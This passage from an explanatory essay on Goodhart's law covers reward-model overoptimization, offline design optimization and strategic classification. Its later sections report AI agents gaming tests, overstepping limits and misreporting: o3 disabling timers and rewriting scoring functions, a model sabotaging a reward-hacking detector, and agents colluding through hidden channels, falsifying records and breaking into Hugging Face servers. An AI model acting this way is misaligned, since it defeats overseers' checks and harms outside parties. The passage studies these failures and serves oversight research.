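The two searches differ when the numbers affect the true value. The score U is the true value V plus the error X, so its gradient is the gradient of V plus the gradient of X. A designer who follows it gains some true value along with the error. Someone making an adversarial example deliberately keeps the change small enough that a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so V stays the same and any change in the network's answer is error.

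In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) run gradient ascent from known designs to find what they call adversarial inputs, where the predictor may be too optimistic, and train the predictor to score these lower. After training, they use the same gradient ascent to choose the final design. They still call the similarity to adversarial examples superficial. One defence against such examples is to make the model's output vary smoothly, but they warn that this may not help a designer if the true value changes abruptly.

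A model can make errors that ordinary testing almost never finds, even on the kind of data it was trained on. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 10 million random test points. But most of the axes of the boundary it had learned were wrong, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres.

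### How true value rises and falls

Measuring this effect in language models is expensive because people would have to judge the answers at every stage of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and treated its scores as the truth. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the gold model.

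They measured optimization by KL divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original language model's. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues wrote d for its square root and found that the gold score R, starting from zero, followed two curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
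- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how fast that gain erodes. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

For best-of-n, the gold score's slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at about 32 answers, for example, the gain would be gone by about 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would not see that the gold score had peaked.

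Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000. The formula predicted the result well, which is much better evidence for it than fitting a curve to the results afterwards.

Larger reward models did better, and α and β changed smoothly as size increased from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, and a larger reward model mainly reduced β. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only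 these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much more capable models.

If the errors had been independent and followed a bell curve, the gold score would have kept rising with the small model's score. Because it fell instead, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which the answers moved beyond what the reward models had learned from. They did not expect their language models to be able to manipulate the score, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

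The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the curves for single questions are much less smooth. In one case, Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with one of the smaller reward models on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers compared | Winning answer, in brief | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
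| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored "pothole" above "sponge," the usual answer to the riddle. So the gold model has errors too, and the experiment can't detect them because it treats the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

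### What later measurements changed

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits *direct alignment* methods, which train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the truth and found that Gao's formula fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The problem therefore remains without a reward model, because the language model still learns from a limited set of comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods such as best-of-n. The proof cannot cover errors that are independent and follow a bell curve, because harder selection does no harm in that case.

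Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of answers relevant to a given question, the average gain is at most

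σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M arises because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. Even perfect use of the data therefore can't do better than picking the best of those 2pM answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Doubling this ceiling requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of relevant answers, so a developer whose data cover 1,000 relevant answers would need to cover about a trillion.

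Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results are therefore strong evidence that extra data bring sharply diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for the square root. The researchers also only selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written, and did not train the model.

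The theory explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not why the true value falls. In the proof, the evaluator scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons, so its scores are right on average for whatever answers the optimizer picks. Smith and Winkler's adjustment uses the same idea. Optimizing hard against such an evaluator would eventually stop helping, but it wouldn't do harm. So the fall that Gao and colleagues measured must come from reward models that are overconfident about answers unlike those in their data.

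In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao's design with newer models and found a worse problem. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available language model. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used them to train other language models by reinforcement learning. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. When the judges that scored immediately were used, their scores rose while the gold judge's scores began to fall, as in the 2022 results.

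With the judges that reasoned, the gold scores also rose and stayed high, which would have counted as success in the earlier experiments. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had learned to avoid the task and add text that led the judge to score its answers highly. The trick also worked on the gold judge, which had played no direct part in this stage of training, and on GPT-4.1, which scores a public test of writing ability. On that test, a model with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

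The small judges may have inherited the gold judge's weaknesses because they learned from its written reasoning, but this would not explain why GPT-4.1 had the same weaknesses. In ordinary accuracy tests after training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well on held-out examples, but optimizing a language model against one kind led to very different behaviour from optimizing against the other.

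### Proteins, materials and robots

In *offline model-based optimization*, researchers train a predictor on past experiments, search for the design with the highest predicted score, and only then make or test it. They use this method where experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous.

Trabucco and colleagues compared several methods on seven such tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of test problems. The simplest was gradient ascent on an ordinary predictor. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table shows the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials.

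| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 |
| DNA sequence for ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.695 |
| DNA sequence for protein binding | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 |

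Plain gradient ascent only takes steps that the predictor rates as improvements. On the Ant task, the best design it produced had a true score about half that of a design already in the data. Its best design for D'Kitty was also slightly worse than one in the data. On the other five tasks, the method beat the best known design, though for the hopping robot the margin was tiny compared with the variation between trials. These comparisons are generous to the method because they use the best of 128 designs, and someone who could test only one would usually do worse.

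The number of adjustable features doesn't explain the difference, since the superconductor task has 86 and the Ant task only 60. The range of possible designs may explain part of it. The protein-binding task uses eight-letter DNA sequences, and there are only 4⁸ = 65,536 of them, so the search can't go very far from the data. It may also matter that the "true" scores for the first three tasks in the table come from another trained model. Of the four tasks with exact scores, only protein binding shows a clear improvement. Seven tasks are too few to settle this, but the experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some reason to worry that two learned models may share errors.

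The predictor that Trabucco and colleagues trained to be cautious was the only one in their comparison to beat the best known design on all seven tasks. More recent work still treats overestimation as a central difficulty. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) warns that gradient ascent tends to exploit "adversarial regions", where an ordinary predictor overestimates a design without any sign of the error.

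Even in theory, a predictor that is accurate on average may not be enough to find a good option. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs of this by Balkanski, Singer and others. One proof uses bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. The lowest point of such a function is easy to find if one can ask for its value anywhere, and a reasonable number of examples is enough to learn to predict its values accurately on average. Yet no method that has only the examples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. The location of the minimum depends on a hidden detail that hardly affects the value of most points, so the examples almost never reveal it. These proofs concern missing the best option, rather than choosing a terrible one by mistake.

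Qian and colleagues prove that for several standard search methods, it is enough for the predictor to be accurate along the path the optimizer takes. This requires far less than accuracy everywhere, but it is somewhat circular because the path depends on the predictor. Their method avoids this circularity by constructing plausible search paths from existing data and learning from those. On five Design-Bench tasks, it had the best average rank of 25 methods, at 3.1.

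### Helper models that the main system can exploit

Many proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on a second AI system to train or check the first. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls the second system a helper. Helpers include reward models and models that look for signs of deception or assist a human judge. The paper argues that all current machine-learning systems that do anything non-trivial are vulnerable to an adversary with moderate resources, and that helpers will probably be vulnerable too. It also argues that a main system trained against a helper will find and exploit the helper's weaknesses.

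This can happen even if the main system is neither intelligent nor hostile. FAR.AI points out that the "adversary" may be the ordinary training algorithm, which keeps whatever raises the score. The risk therefore depends on how the designers use the helper. It is high if the helper supplies the training signal, because training then rewards exploiting the helper. It is lower if the main system only imitates human examples, or if the helper checks the finished system once. But developers whose expensive system fails a check will probably adjust it and try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass the check without fixing the problem. These risk ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgements.

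The best evidence for the first step of the argument comes from Go. FAR.AI researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. Their program used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It still won 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions, thousands of times more than superhuman play requires. So a system can be extremely good on average and still have weaknesses that a search can find with much less computing power than was used to train the system.

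The Go program was a true adversary, since it could win only if KataGo lost. Its success therefore shows that such weaknesses exist, but not that an optimizer without that aim would find them. As evidence that one would, FAR.AI cites reward models that give high scores to gibberish, which forces developers to keep the language model close to its starting point. The experiment by Liu and colleagues three years later is much stronger evidence, because ordinary training against a helper produced a way to mislead that helper and two stronger judges.

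### How far the likeness to attack goes

In *The Goodhart Game*, John Maxwell (2019) objected to comparing adversarial examples with Goodhart's law. With Goodhart's law, he argued, the AI picks an input that maximizes something. It may handle that input badly, but nobody chose the input for that reason. He thought the two had little in common beyond the fact that every model is wrong about some inputs, though he allowed that both may push a model away from the kind of data on which it performs well.

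Maxwell also thought that resistance to adversarial examples was too demanding a standard. Suppose one model is right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, and their errors are unrelated. Someone with access to both can look for inputs on which they disagree, and the less accurate model will be wrong in about ten out of eleven of those cases. Any model that makes errors can therefore be attacked by someone with a better one, and complete security would require complete accuracy. A commenter replied that this definition of an adversarial example was too broad. If a program labels a close-up of the sun as a cat, that is a mistake, but it is unlike the subtly altered images that worry researchers. Maxwell answered that he counted any input deliberately chosen to make a classifier fail as an adversarial example.

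As a better test, he suggested giving a program some labelled data from an unknown function, asking it to name the input with the highest value, and scoring it by how far that input's value falls below the true maximum. This is almost exactly offline model-based optimization, so Design-Bench can test his objection. He noted that a program could often do well by choosing the best input in the data. That rule would have beaten plain gradient ascent on the Ant and D'Kitty tasks but done worse on the other five.

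Those five tasks and the first part of Gao's curves support Maxwell. Moderate optimization against a flawed evaluator often improves the output, which an attack on the evaluator doesn't normally do. This also counts against the strongest reading of FAR.AI's argument, since a helper can have exploitable weaknesses and still be useful if the optimization stops early enough.

But the experiments show that optimization, like an attack, moves towards the evaluator's errors, because an optimizer selects for high scores whether they come from good designs or overestimates. Past the peak of Gao's curve, further rises in the score come with an average loss of true value, much as they would in an attack. The result from Liu and colleagues is even harder to describe as mere error in parts of the input space, because the model had found a persuasive trick that worked on judges it had never trained against.

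Maxwell's objection still holds in one respect. An optimizer takes the option with the highest score, while an attacker looks for the most damaging option that still scores well enough. For the riddle about holes and water, the small reward model's top-scoring answer out of 30,000 was the pothole, which the gold model also scored higher than any other answer in the table. An attacker choosing from the same answers could have submitted the tornado, which the small reward model scored almost as highly but the gold model scored below a typical answer.

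## AI agents that game a test knowing it is not what was asked

Unlike the vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, which contained no description of what its owner wanted, a current language model can usually describe what its users want and which shortcuts they would object to. Developers also run such models as *agents*, using a program that lets the model issue commands on a computer, shows it the results, and repeats this for hours or even days. So when an agent exploits a flaw in a test, it makes sense to ask whether the agent recognized that nobody had requested this.

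### Four steps from exploitation to attack

Four steps lead from blind exploitation to attack. The system comes across a flaw, recognizes that using it isn't what was asked, conceals what it did, and adapts when somebody tries to stop it. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster might write a version that scores well because it stops the test's clock.

Anyone can read the code, or time the program with a clock that the agent can't reach, to confirm that the agent found a flaw in the test. Neither check shows whether the agent knew this was not what was asked, since a blind search over millions of programs might also have found one that stops the clock.

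An agent would show that it knew a trick was unwanted if it said so before using the trick, or used it only for tasks it could not do honestly. Asking the agent afterwards gives weaker evidence, because it may correctly judge the finished plan to be improper without having considered this while making it.

To show that an agent concealed something, evaluators need evidence that its report differs from what it did, and some sign that the difference depends on who will look. A misleading comment in the code might just be a mistake, but that is a poor explanation if the comment is misleading only when the agent expects a check. It also matters whether the agent is fooling an automatic scorer or the company's staff.

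One can test for adaptation by blocking a trick and watching for another, but adaptation over many rounds of training doesn't require any awareness. The vacuum cleaner's training would have produced a new trick after a repair, even though no part of that process recognized anything. An agent that reads about a check and works out a way around it during a single run is much more like a burglar studying an alarm.

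Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they act. Reading it can help show whether a model knowingly gamed a test, but this works better for complicated schemes than for simple ones. METR (2025), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave models clues and tested whether an automatic monitor could detect their use from the reasoning. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the monitor almost always detected it. A model that can use a clue without working anything out does not have to mention it, so reasoning that leaves out the clue is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning. If developers penalize a model for writing about cheating, it may learn not to cheat, or it may keep cheating without writing about it.

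### What METR found in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) takes most of its examples from OpenAI's o3, which METR had given automatically scored programming and AI research tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program o3 submitted found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

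How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR counted 8 cases in 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and 39 in 128 (30%) on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model can see the entire scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may also draw the model's attention to that option. But the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and METR ran the model on them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

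These counts are probably too low. METR looked for cheating in an earlier model's runs in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, but the transcript reader found two that the score check missed, and the score check found one that the transcript reader missed. There may have been others that both missed. By contrast, *EvilGenie* (2025), which introduces a set of programming tasks built to measure this behaviour, reports that model judges detected unambiguous cheating very well and that extra hidden tests added little.

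Some cases are ambiguous even to a careful reader. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from the problem's data, although the data contained no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because training had probably instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

The evidence that agents know they are not doing what was asked is stronger. After o3 produced one of its plans to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions had matched what the user wanted. METR also added instructions to the task on which o3 had always cheated, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat.

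| Added instruction, in brief | Plans to cheat in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Researchers will use this to combat Alzheimer's, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

The differences amount to two or three runs in 20, which could easily be chance. Whatever o3 understood of the designer's intentions made little difference to what it did. METR acknowledges that o3 may have treated the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and that the Alzheimer's story may have looked contrived. People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way, though a few had cheated more simply, for instance by starting their clock late.

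The o3 results are strong evidence that a system can understand the true goal V and still exploit the proxy U. Training had rewarded scores, and the model understood what the scores were for but did not pursue it. Older examples of reward hacking could be explained by ignorance alone. In a well-known case, an AI system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected points instead of finishing the race, but it had no general knowledge from which to work out that people meant it to race.

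The model hardly concealed its cheating. It described its tricks in code comments, and METR called the cheating relatively benign because it was so easy to spot. With OpenAI's help, METR also ran a classifier over the reasoning from 2,752 past queries to o3. The flagged cases that METR read did contain reasoning about cheating, which is good evidence that the classifier raised few false alarms. METR saw only ten of the unflagged cases, too few to judge reliably how often the classifier missed cheating.

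METR worried that developers would respond to cheating by penalizing models whenever a monitor detected it. Such training favours honest work, but it equally favours cheating that the monitor misses. METR cited experiments in which strong training of this kind produced models that evaded the monitor. It therefore preferred that developers use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fix them. It added that if blatant cheating disappeared, that would be a reason to look more carefully.

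### Cheating that spreads

METR saw only finished models, so it could not determine what else models learn from training on flawed tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process, chosen because they were known to be exploitable.

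The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. When they gave it programming work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

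Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable all helped. The last measure reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. One plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for behaviour it interprets as forbidden teaches it to do forbidden things more generally, whereas if the cheating is permitted, the model learns only to cheat. This would also explain why permission given during training had a large effect, while METR's prohibitions, given to a finished model, had little.

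The researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose exploitable tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens in normal training. It does show that the first of the four steps can lead to the third. Rewarding a model only for passing tests can lead it to hide its aims and sabotage checks, even when no designer or opponent wants that.

### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

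Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR's main measure of capability is the *time horizon*. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

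| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The interval in the middle row extends to more than five years.

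To see why so few runs matter, suppose a test includes ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. The agent solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon appears to be under 20 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon appears to be well over 20 hours. The test is meant to measure how many of the ten the agent could have solved honestly, which could be anywhere from three to eight. Even with 1,000 tasks in the same proportions, the honest rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

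Leaving out the five cheated tasks gives three successes in five, or 60%. This assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks, without cheating, as it did on the others. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard to do honestly, 60% is too high. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a long time horizon. Even the strict rule can give too high a figure, because it counts any cheating that METR missed as success.

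Collecting more data reduces ordinary measurement noise, but this error comes from the system being measured and probably grows with its ability, since extracting hidden source code takes skill. Researchers studying over-optimized reward models could compare the proxy with a separate gold score that the optimizer did not use, but METR had no equivalent. It said that none of its three figures was a robust measurement, and judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI supplied those other results and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

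METR found the overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught this, it would probably also catch worse things, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that visibly misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

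### The Hugging Face break-in

METR published that assessment on 26 June 2026. Within three weeks, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident.

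The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string of characters called the *flag*. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full ability of its models, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The people who built ExploitGym put the share at 30% to 40%, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved.

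Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some discovered that they could leave messages for each other through a shared internal service. Over six days in July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. On average, each of those tasks therefore came up about 47 times as often as each of the other 700.

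Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag illegitimately. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, which led to the break-in. Some hoped Hugging Face held information about the scorer, and after one agent found a way in on 11 July, hundreds followed.

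About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 are a small and unusual group, mostly ones that had got stuck and looked for a workaround. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

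OpenAI wrote that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The researchers had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most agents had both motives. When limited to one motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. Their reading still seems better, because the agents already had a way to produce the flags but thought they lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned.

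Neither motive fully explains why some agents ended their own runs early, or risked crashing them, so that others could learn something about the scorer. One agent wrote that its "own utility" might already be near zero and concluded that sacrifice was rational. Of the 100 cases, 21 were tagged as showing an interest in helping other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over to settings without one.

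### How far up the steps the agents went

There is good evidence that the agents knew the activity was not what was asked. The researchers' scans found many agents writing that it was outside their task, and none concluding that it was an intended part of it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and the instructions allowed agents to use only the intended weakness. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another blocked a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Such restraint was rare. A more typical agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

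The agents also concealed their actions, mostly from automated systems. At least 20% of those studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, they succeeded in falsifying a record, but all the cases the researchers found were small, obvious trials. The agents' reasoning in these cases always concerned the automatic scorer. Agents also frequently reasoned about getting past automatic security checks at both companies. They hid things from people much less often. In the clearest cases, they attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files at Hugging Face.

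The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer that read their transcripts would have seen it. The researchers suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If so, the reasoning was informative because nobody had optimized it. However, there was far too much text for people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, and that model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

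The agents adapted to countermeasures without further training. Their whole effort against the imaginary transcript check was an attempt to defeat a countermeasure, and it took place within single runs. When Hugging Face blocked connections that looked automated, agents searched for connections that did not.

However, when OpenAI searched its records, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the main model in the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a post on a local website a certain time. The site offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time that way, which also earned a reward. OpenAI did not want agents to break into things when they lacked a tool, but it had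 rewarded them for doing so in training.

In June, METR had offered reassurance on the assumption that noticing misbehaviour would be enough. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, when agents in an earlier ExploitGym run were already misusing the same internal service. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the known flaws and restarted the tests. Within about a day, agents had found another way to leave messages.

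### Whose adversaries they were

The people closest to the incident have mostly said that the agents meant no harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, which describes error more than hostility.

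But an adversary needn't be malicious, and the forger of electricity-meter tokens wasn't. The agents were adversaries of the test because their aim required it to fail. ExploitGym is meant to test whether an agent can use a given weakness, so an agent with an impossible task can pass only if the test wrongly counts it as able to.

The agents were adversaries of Hugging Face's access controls for the same reason, since they were trying to get information that the controls existed to withhold. But they had nothing to gain from damaging Hugging Face. One of them held a credential that a saboteur would have used to reboot or delete the company's servers, and it left them alone because of the ethical risk.

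The agents' goal made little difference to the engineers who had to remove them. The engineers revoked the credentials and cut off access, as they would have with a criminal. The goal matters more to anyone trying to predict an attack, because a company usually starts by asking who would want what it has. Hugging Face could hardly have expected intrusions from AI agents taking a test and looking for clues about its scorer, which, as far as the agents ever discovered, had no connection with Hugging Face.

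The reason for an attack also affects what would stop it. A thief who wants a company's data will still want it after the company improves its locks. These agents attacked because their tasks were impossible and their training had rewarded getting around obstacles, and OpenAI controlled both. In OpenAI's early experiments, running the agents with the instructions and software that its customers' versions use could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Removing the impossible tasks should also help, but OpenAI says that ensuring every task can be solved in the intended way is difficult at the scale of its training.

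## People and firms that adapt to a rule

OpenAI could change its agents' tasks and training, but a school that ranks applicants or a bank that scores borrowers can change only its rule, not the people it judges. Those people want a place or a loan, and once they know what the rule rewards, they supply more of it, even though most have nothing against the school or the bank.

### The Lucas critique and Campbell's law

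In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized the way governments used statistical models to compare policies. The models described how people had behaved under past policies, but people choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a new policy changes the relationships the models rely on. The classic example is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. If a government relies on this pattern and raises inflation to increase employment, firms and workers come to expect the inflation and build it into prices and wages, and the extra jobs disappear. The *Lucas critique* applies even to a model that fits the past perfectly and forecasts the next quarter well.

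*Campbell's law*, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is the finding that metrics distort behaviour and lead participants to try to exploit them, as Manheim (2018) describes it in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Manheim thinks Campbell probably reached this finding before Goodhart, and one of his examples shows the difference between their ideas. Students who sit at the front of a class usually get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, that pattern will probably disappear, even though no student has tried to exploit it. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade depends on where students sit, they have a reason to take the front seats, and grades become a worse measure of learning.

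### A game between a school and its applicants

The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. Parents who found out could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a two-player game. *Jury* publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. *Contestant*, representing the applicants, sees the rule and may change their features at a known cost. Jury wants decisions that are correct for the original features, while Contestant tries to maximize acceptances minus the cost of the changes. Because Jury moves first, her best rule is the one that works best after the applicants have responded.

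Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant and each extra point of score costs 0.1. An applicant 4 points short pays 0.4 and gains 1. One who is 12 points short would have to pay 1.2, so she does not try to raise her score. Everyone up to 10 points short therefore raises their score to the threshold and stops there, because further points would cost money and gain nothing.

Hardt and colleagues chose not to treat the school and its applicants as pure opponents, because both benefit when a good college admits a good student. Applicants won't spend more on a place than it is worth to them, so a school that knows this value and the cost of gaining points can work out the most points any applicant will pay for. A saboteur might spend more than the place is worth to the applicant. If he thought it worth 5 to get an unqualified applicant in, he could pay for 50 points.

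Some applicants are still adversaries in the same sense as the forger of electricity-meter tokens. If the school wants people with an original score of at least 60, someone who starts at 55 and raises their score gains only if the school admits them by mistake. Manheim's post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* classifies responses to incentives as adversarial Goodhart for a similar reason, and calls them the cobra effect, after a story in which a bounty on cobras led people to breed them. But a qualified applicant may raise her score in the same way if the school raises its threshold, and she wants the school to make the right decision.

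### Who pays for a higher threshold

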